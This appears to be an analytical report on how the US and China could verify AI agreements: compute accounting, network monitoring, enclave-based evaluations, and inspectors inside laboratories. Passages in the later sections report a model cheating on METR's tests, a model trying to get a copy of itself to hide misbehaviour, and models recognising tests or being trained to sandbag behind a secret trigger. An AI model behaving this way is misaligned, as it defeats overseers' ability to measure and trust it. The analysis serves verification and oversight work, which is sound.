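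Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Almost a year later, Cankaya and colleagues had only a design for a device and a software simulation of it, which handled 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues note that other companies' equipment already processes traffic at roughly that speed, so the gap may not be hard to close. But nobody has tested whether the finished device would resist attack by a state, and that testing could take much longer than building it.

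### Whose hardware both sides would trust

Neither government has good reason to trust the other's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Whether or not the complaint was justified, it would be hard to ask Beijing to accept a signature from an American chip as proof of American restraint. Washington would have the same doubts about a signature from a Huawei chip.

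More openness about chip designs would only partly solve this. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the methods that might work would destroy the chip. Inspectors could take apart a sample, but they could not be sure the remaining chips were identical. The companies that design and make the chips would also have to reveal valuable secrets.

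For this reason, Cankaya's draft advises researchers to stop looking for a complex chip that both rivals can trust. It proposes that each side bring its own computers and share only simple parts, such as glass splitters and one-way links, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Monitoring devices are also easier to share than AI chips. They don't need the most advanced circuits, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory.

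Repeating the work is harder without trusted chips, because the results have to match those from the prover's hardware. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip. Cankaya's draft offers a cheaper solution, in which a simple trusted computer sends the inputs to a fast but untrusted chip and withholds the prover's claimed result. A compromised chip could not simply return that result, because it would not have access to it.

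### Work missing from the record

Random checks can expose false entries in a record, but they cannot find work that the prover left out, including work done on undeclared compute. Even in a declared data centre, the verifier needs a way to confirm that the record covers everything the chips did.

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. Sensors would measure electricity use, and the verifier would look for jobs that seemed too slow or used too much power. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the measurements were wrong by 5 per cent, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations could go unnoticed, which is more than the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error. Fewer agreements will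 be able to tolerate such an error as developers learn to do more with less compute.

The verifier could also check that a machine had no room for a hidden job by sending enough random data to fill its memory and then asking for pieces of it at short notice. A machine that still held another model would not have room for all the data. Cankaya's draft estimates that filling the main memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours. This would interrupt normal work, so a verifier could do it only occasionally. Nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can reliably verify that an answer came from the right machine.

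The tap could also miss information that a dishonest operator hides in a model's ordinary answers, because small rounding differences prevent the verifier from checking every word exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Being able to repeat the computation exactly would close most of this gap, which is another reason exact repetition matters.

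The agreement's own rules would leave some work out of the record too. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no simple way to separate these jobs from AI training. He would therefore exempt some chips at first, then press owners to bring more into the system. A reader of Cankaya's draft warned that a strict regime would encourage both honest and dishonest developers to move their most important work to chips outside it. This objection is strongest if the exempt share is large or monitoring makes chips much slower.

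### Telling training from inference

Under some agreements, the verifier would need to know only that each chip was running finished models (inference), not training new ones. Baker and colleagues consider power use and similar measurements useful as supporting evidence but too coarse to verify most rules, because they cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

Another option is to make large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest placing chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could answer customers' questions, which involve little data, but it could not exchange training corrections quickly enough to join a large run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code.

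Training requires far more data traffic between groups of chips than generating text does. If each chip in a group of 128 H100s produced 2,000 tokens per second, and each token took up 200 bytes including packaging, the group would need to send about 51 megabytes per second. One set of weight updates for a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes. At 51 megabytes per second, sending it would take almost 11 hours, and 100,000 training steps would take more than 120 years. Working alone, the group could perform only about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days.

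The limit would work less well against reinforcement learning, because chips that only produce attempts at tasks need far less data traffic. A limit that allowed normal service might still allow some of this work. Training methods that exchange less data would also weaken the limit. The limit would be most useful for an agreement about pre-training. The verifier would still have to check samples of the work to see whether the model was learning from its attempts.

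### What a yes or no gives away

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and a series of answers can reveal a lot. Suppose the verifier knows that a training run used between zero and 10²⁷ FLOP, and it can ask whether the run was larger than any number it chooses. By halving the range each time, it could find the size to within 10²⁴ FLOP after ten questions. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier could ask them. If the only permitted question was whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, asking it again about the same run would reveal nothing new.

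Failed checks can also leak information. A computer on the verifier's side could be rigged to disagree with the others, and each disagreement would send out one bit. A few bits could not describe a model, but they could reveal whether a particular project exists. Cankaya's draft suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if it is exceeded. The draft allows almost no leakage from the shared facility, because the verifier's computers there handle the prover's models and data directly.

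The hashes also show when a data centre is busy, even if nobody can read the files behind them. Daley warned that a rival could combine this kind of pattern with other intelligence. The prover could send filler data to hide quiet periods, but would have to store and explain that data too. The pattern would reveal more if the taps sat deeper inside the data centre, because they would record more of the training itself.

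A "no" from a check would reveal much more than a "yes", because the prover would probably have to open more of its records to show that the reported violation was a mistake. An honest state must consider what it would have to disclose after a false alarm as well as what it discloses in a normal check. If false alarms are common or the follow-up procedure has no limits, the verifier could eventually see many of the secrets the system was supposed to protect.

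## Testing the model instead of inspecting the run

A developer can let a rival test a finished model without disclosing any training records. The rival sets tasks, and the results are evidence of what the model can do. Testing suits a limit on capabilities, which a rival could otherwise check only indirectly, by counting chips or operations. Testing also takes far less computation than repeating part of a training run.

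In a structured evaluation, the developer keeps its weights secret, the tester keeps its questions secret, and both agree in advance to reveal only a limited result, such as a score or a pass. The tester's secrets matter as much as the developer's. A government's best questions for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may draw on classified knowledge. Questions also lose their value once the developer has them, because it can train the model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

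Passing a test can signal restraint, because a state that has kept to the limit can present its best model, while a state with a forbidden model has to hide it or disguise what it can do.

### Keeping the weights and the questions apart

Most outside testers send their questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before launch. But the developer's computers handle the questions in readable form, so the tester relies on the developer's promise not to keep them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external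 evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially badly.

A secure enclave gives both sides more protection. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory and uses attestation to show which software it is running. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each checks that the enclave is running the agreed program, then enters a number. The program outputs which one is richer, deletes the numbers and shuts down.

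Encrypted computation would achieve the same result without special hardware. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides split their data into pieces that are meaningless on their own and calculate with them. Homomorphic encryption lets one computer work on data it can't read and return an encrypted answer. Both are still far too slow for ordinary use with large models.

| Form of test | What the developer can learn | What the tester can learn | What they have to trust |
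|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | The questions and answers | The answers | The developer |
| Copy of the weights | Only what the tester reports | The whole model | The tester |
| Secure enclave | The agreed result | The agreed result | The chip maker and the host of the computer |
| Encrypted computation | The agreed result | The agreed result | The mathematics and the software |

### Two pilots with secure enclaves

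*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first pilot between a government institute and an AI company. In 2024, the British institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, used an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Each side first published a mock version of its secret material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The enclave then received the real material over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

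The "real" material was a stand-in too. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test consisted of five rows from a public set of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and the rest went on writing the code and agreeing to it, with everyone on the same call. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run. The institute's researchers could see the design of the model, and Anthropic could read the test code. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation when neither had anything to lose.

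In the second pilot, which Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in November 2026, both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model for harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

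The code was harder to protect than the data, because each side's program could contain secrets. The design lets a side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This did not fully work in the pilot, because Gemini depended on some of Google's own functions and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted a set-up it could not completely inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source.

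Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. An enclave protects the tester as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude. That assumption is reasonable when a friendly institute tests a company's model, but a Chinese tester would have to trust Google, Intel and Nvidia.

AVERI's staff also read the model's answers to judge them. This is harmless for hate speech, but if the test asked for a working cyberattack, the answers would give a rival the capability that the two governments wanted to limit. The grading would then have to happen inside the enclave, with only the verdict released. Trask and colleagues published no scores from either test.

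The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. The 2024 team warned that large groups of enclaves might leak information about a model through the timing of messages between chips. Trask and colleagues name such groups as their next step.

### What a result proves

A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right instructions or tools. A state that wants to show restraint has to rely on failures, which are weaker evidence than successes.

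Failure in testing does not prove that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time under the same conditions. But if a model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a user who also tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and can use it if they have some way to recognise a correct answer.

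A test result also covers only the model the developer presents. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the best score. A state that had promised to stay below a limit would have the opposite incentive and could submit its weakest version. Better test questions would not reveal that it had done so, or that it had a stronger model, finished or still in training, on another cluster.

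In the example of two restrained states, a monitor without false alarms had to detect at least 53 per cent of violations. For a test, two things have to go right:

detection probability = chance that the forbidden model is the one tested × chance that the testers draw out the forbidden ability

If each chance is 70 per cent, the detection probability is 49 per cent, below the 69 per cent required when false alarms are at 5 per cent. To meet that requirement, each chance would have to be about 83 per cent. A state with a secret model could push the first chance close to zero, and then the testers' skill would hardly matter.

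### Making sure it is the right model

Scher and Thiergart discuss how a government could confirm that an evaluation is authentic, meaning that the testers examined the right model and followed the agreed procedure. They describe several methods:

- An enclave hashes the weights and code during the test and signs the result. The deployed model runs in an enclave too, and an inspector compares the hashes. To tie the model to a declared training run, the verifier repeats the end of the run and checks that it produces the same weights.
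- The developer keeps a tamper-proof history of every change to the model. Inspectors could then confirm that a released model differs only slightly from the one they tested. This is useful because developers often keep changing a model between the outside test and the release.
- The verifier repeats some of the tests that the developer reports, in a data centre that both sides trust. If the model is on public sale, the verifier can also send it the same questions later and see whether it performs about as well as before.
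- Inspectors with access to the code run the tests alongside the developer's staff. This needs no new technology but exposes the most.

Comparing hashes can detect substitution only for models the verifier knows about. It can show that the chatbot on sale is the one that passed the tests, which is useful if the agreement restricts what companies may release. If the agreement limits what a state may build, the verifier needs to link models to training runs, which requires a complete record of chip use that nobody can yet guarantee.

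Scher and Thiergart would also use ordinary intelligence gathering to look for signs of a stronger model. A government that had one would probably want to use it, and some uses, such as rapid industrial automation, would be visible. They single out AI research and cyber operations, the uses a rival would fear most, as ones that might stay hidden.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would take one to four years to develop a way to prove that the model tested was the same one that had been trained and deployed. The Gemini pilot suggests that the basic equipment arrived roughly when they expected, though not in a form that would withstand a hostile state. They regard security as a fairly narrow technical problem, but are less hopeful about whether tests measure what they should, which they describe as a long-term scientific problem.

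### One model, three scores

An evaluation by METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, shows how much a measured capability can depend on scoring. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

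METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours but widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. With cheating counted as failure, Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

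If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would comply with it under the usual scoring rule and violate it under either of the others. Sol's highest time horizon figure is 24 times its lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about a year and a half of progress, the same length as the lead over China that Trump has claimed. The two governments would have to agree on a scoring rule before either had a result to defend.

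A model that steals the answer to a programming task has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, but not that it can do the programming. A treaty on cyber capabilities ought to count the break-in. Separate scores for the task and the break-in would be more informative than one number.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, and information about internal incidents. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on secret information. A foreign government would get much less help, and a rival state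 would have less reason to believe a report that the developer could censor.

### When a model recognises the test

Testers assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual or hide what it can do. METR reported that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI disclosed attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These findings show that a current model can notice when it is being tested, which would make deliberate failure possible. They do not prove that Sol deliberately scored low, and its cheating suggests that it was trying to score high.

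A state that had broken a capability limit might also want its model to fail the test. It could train the model to answer badly whenever a question looked like part of an inspection, or to use its full ability only after a secret phrase. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training on those exact questions, but it does not help much if all questions about dangerous pathogens look alike.

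Testers can respond by training the model further on the forbidden task, which may reveal an ability it has been hiding, or by examining its internal calculations. Both require much deeper access than asking questions. Testers could do some of this work in an enclave, but the two sides would have to agree on what they may run and take away. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the rivals might one day build an AI evaluator together, which could study the weights in detail and report only its verdict. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

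A test that finds little misbehaviour may become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether they had merely learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release cannot settle this without deep access to a company's internal systems, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

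### Whether showing capability calms a rival

Even an accurate test could make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

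A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the team behind no longer gains by taking more risks to catch up. If e is 1, a gap of 0.3 leads to a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a gap of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks because they expect to be behind.

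The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The United States and China know a lot about their own models, so the last two columns matter most for them. Testing each other's models would move them towards the last column. This raises the risk in the second and third rows, because the teams may discover that they are close in capability, but lowers it in the fourth. Armstrong and colleagues call their result a curse of too much information, but it depends on strong enmity or on capability mattering much more than risk-taking.

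It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 98 per cent if m is 20. In a decisive race a small sacrifice of safety can change the winner, so two states that learn they are close will cut corners. If luck matters more, neither gains enough by doing so, and the benefit of finding out that the gap is wide outweighs the danger. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, sharing information about capabilities reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases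 it above that.

They expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of something that already exists. That describes the next large language model fairly well, because developers have a good idea of what more computing power will bring. It fits fully automated AI research less well, because one laboratory might find a much better method by luck. Nobody knows how to measure m for the whole race.

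Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force without proving its claims, and the United States, which believed it was behind, built missiles quickly. Sputnik, launched in October 1957, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race, and an American satellite followed four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and did not set off a race.

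These cases fit the theory only partly. By 1961 American officials knew that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand, although such a wide and visible gap should have calmed the race. The American government kept building despite accurate information about a weak rival, perhaps because factories, budgets and promises to voters were already in place.

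Both models leave out the possibility that the states agree to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which studies competing firms, a high enough risk of disaster makes each firm willing to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot monitor one another well, the result is a war of attrition. The firms in that case don't know whether a rival has stopped, and a test score mainly measures how good the rival's model is.

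For two states that may be close, a yes-or-no answer about a fixed limit is therefore safer than a score. It can show that neither state's declared model has crossed the limit without revealing to either state how near the other is to it. If one state failed, its rival would still be alarmed, but in that case the rival needs to know.

### What an exchange of testing practice could communicate

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed in November is a much smaller step than any of these tests, because neither state would have to share results. According to Semafor, he had said in May that the talks had a different aim, which was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

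Model testing suits both sides as a topic for talks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical talks more than political ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with tests for extreme risks, since testing in both countries is new and mostly lacks common standards. It suggests discussing how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. It would exclude from the talks specialist knowledge in fields such as biology and the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data.

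Each government could learn from such an exchange which dangers the other takes seriously and how competent its testers are. The two could also agree on common definitions, including a rule on cheating. Without these, any later comparison of results would end in argument. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise treats testing protocols and red teaming as a key part of the talks.

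Sharing testing methods would be very weak evidence of restraint. A racing state also wants to know what its models can do and to find their faults before customers or enemies do, so it would share and collect testing methods as willingly as a restrained one. Sharing also carries a risk, because a state that knows exactly how its rival tests models can prepare a model to pass. The two sides could limit this risk by sharing their procedures and scoring rules but keeping the questions secret.

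The American and Chinese governments could learn more by both testing models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. If their testers examined both models separately and then compared scores, they would find out how far their methods disagree before a treaty depended on those methods. Neither government would have to reveal a private model, and a developer could not substitute a weaker one, because both sides could check the hash of the weights.

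Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority, while officials with authority lack the capacity to test frontier models. An American or Chinese delegation might therefore agree on a sound test that its government cannot require companies to take.

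## Inspectors inside laboratories, and several methods together

A test covers only the model that a developer presents, but an inspector inside the laboratory can ask about others. Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up came from AI systems that Anthropic had not released, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A rival that counted chips would have missed the speed-up, and one that tested public models might have missed it too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that the pace had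 not changed, apart from one jump.

### The case for whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes that rivals accept disclosure. American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to each other's leading AI companies, and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see as much as a company's head of information security.

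The plan relies on monitoring that the companies already do. They log their experiments and the jobs they send to their chips, and according to the commentary, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search this material for signs of a violation, then question staff or examine the machines.

Inspectors inside laboratories could check even a ban on automated AI research. They would start with the jobs that used the most compute and find out whether those jobs were research on new capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work alone, track how much computing power a company uses to run its own models, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs. After pre-training, they could allow further training in some subjects, such as medicine, and refuse it in others. None of this requires new technology, so inspections could begin as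 soon as the two governments agreed, and engineers could develop better monitoring devices during the slowdown.

The proposal rests on three premises: the companies' secrets already leak to rival states, large projects are hard to hide, and only political will is missing.

### Whether the secrets have already leaked

AI Frontiers points to engineers who change employers, discoveries that staff share on internal message boards, insiders whom a foreign government could bribe or threaten, and hardware that spies could tamper with on its way to the data centre. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that in September Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed users to its Claude model to capture the exchanges as training data. In The Trajectory's *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders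 of the consultancy Gladstone AI, also describe continuing espionage in Western laboratories.

The Claude case shows that answers leak, not that methods do. A laboratory that already had Claude's weights would have little need to collect its answers. Anthropic also behaves as if it still has secrets to protect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds its models' architecture even from the METR evaluators in its offices, because they may also work for other companies. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy cuts to METR's report on the grounds that the full text could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic also has American competitors, so its caution does not prove that Chinese intelligence lacks the information.

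A deal can be possible even if only part of what inspectors would reveal has already leaked. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspection that shifted 0.8 of conflict value to the verifier made a deal impossible. If leaks had already shifted some of that value, inspections would add only the rest. A deal becomes possible once leaks have shifted about 0.49, or three-fifths of the 0.8, provided that inspectors also detect at least 79 per cent of attempts to cheat. Leaks must therefore have already done most of the damage in both countries.

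Read-only access would not prevent copying, because an AI agent with access to the logs could summarise years of failed experiments in a few hours. If the company supplied the agent, its secrets would be safer, but the inspectors would have to trust a tool that the company had trained.

Inspectors would also learn which engineers were worth recruiting and where a data centre was most vulnerable. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could still slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. Officials in Washington or Beijing would notice that inspections would help the other country prepare such attacks. Iraq had the same worry about inspections exposing its president to attack, and a data centre is much harder to move to safety afterwards.

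### Whether a large project could stay hidden

AI Frontiers proposes finding hidden projects by counting chips and checking satellite images and electricity use. These methods are much better at finding large projects than small ones.

Inspectors inside the companies would add evidence about staff. If thirty of a laboratory's best engineers left for an unidentified employer, inspectors who knew them would probably notice. Such evidence would be less useful if a secret project recruited new graduates or had AI systems do most of the research. The proposal covers only companies, so it would miss a cluster run by the armed forces or an intelligence agency, which neither government is likely to open to inspectors.

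China has about a seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. If 5 per cent of each country's chips escaped the count, the United States could hide about seven times as much computing power as China could. Beijing would therefore have more reason than Washington to doubt this part of the proposal.

### Whether only political will is missing

A shared danger could make both countries willing to act. AI Frontiers argues that rogue agents or terrorists with AI-designed weapons would harm both, no matter which one built the model. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

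The governments' record is less encouraging. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side took the talks seriously while the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to export controls. In the same article, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Center thinks the situation has since improved a little, because more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously and China's leaders discuss them more openly.

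Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. An essay from NIPP (2026), a nuclear strategy think tank, claims that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Whole-lab inspection would partly address this worry, since American inspectors would not have to rely on Chinese courts to enforce the rules. But the inspectors could do little about a secret project outside the inspected companies.

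The Harris brothers disagree with the proposal more directly. They interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for a report titled *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi together instead. The United States would then need to verify that China had stopped, and he says the technology to do that confidently does not exist today. The brothers want Washington to prepare enforcement tools before such an accident.

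The Senate is a smaller obstacle than Harris suggests. The 1972 agreement that froze missile numbers was not a treaty under American law and took effect after simple majorities in both houses of Congress approved it. Two presidents could also make a political commitment without a vote, although the next president could drop it just as easily.

The disagreement over verification is partly about how much is enough. Human inspectors could confirm within days that Anthropic or DeepSeek had stopped a known training run, but not that China or the United States had stopped everywhere, which is what a frightened president would want to know. Harris is therefore more convincing about hidden projects, and AI Frontiers about known laboratories.

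The two governments also cannot treat political will and technology as separate problems, because it takes far less political will to accept an inspection that reveals little. The commentary cites the American and Russian inspectors who once counted warheads by hand at each other's bases. But those inspectors saw covered missiles at agreed sites, and during the INF talks Washington abandoned its own proposal for much wider access.

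### Managed access and a joint secretariat

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for inspecting sites that contain unrelated secrets. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state must admit the inspectors but can manage what they see. The convention's verification annex lets the state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present. The state can also have inspectors pick a random sample of buildings to enter. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

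In the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute. States have used similar protections in routine inspections and practice exercises. As a further safeguard, Congress passed a law in 1998 allowing the US president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

Managed access is harder to apply to AI because the evidence and the secrets are in the same place. A chemical inspector can take a sample from a pipe while the computers are off, but an AI inspector would lose most of the evidence if the computers were off. Random selection would still work. A company could list its thousand largest jobs by number, and inspectors could pick fifty at random to examine with the model's design and training data blacked out. If 20 of the thousand were forbidden and an examination always exposed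 them, the inspectors would find at least one about 65 per cent of the time. They would still need to know that the list was complete.

The two governments would also have to decide who employs the inspectors. If each sends its own officials, everything they learn goes straight to a rival. Under the chemical convention, inspectors instead work for the technical secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body. A joint secretariat for AI could keep the details confidential and report only whether each state had complied. But its staff could still feel loyal to their home countries, and most people who understand frontier training work for the companies under inspection. Spies would also target its files. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers, accusing them of trying to hack the OPCW from a car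 parked outside.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can tell inspectors about projects that do not appear in any log. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods that need the least new technology. They suggest that whistleblowers report privately and only about violations of the agreement, so that the programme does not lead to leaks of other information.

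Whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know about a project. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent for a secret project with 200 staff, but only 18 per cent for one with 20. A government would choose those 20 for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further. As AI systems become able to do more of the research, fewer people have to keep the secret.

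Interviews in Iraq show how hard it is to protect witnesses. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Chief inspector Hans Blix reported that by early March 2003 inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms.

Even in a democracy, employees may be afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An agreement between states would therefore need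 to make it legal in both countries to report to inspectors, and give witnesses somewhere to live if their own government ignored that law.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A milder form of inspection has already begun in the United States. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". The White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, also calls for outside auditors. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the accord only says what companies "should" do and is not legally binding.

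Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies. Testers usually received a finished model shortly before release, but the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, which it pays for the work and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, which accepts no payment from the companies, had begun work with access similar to an employee's.

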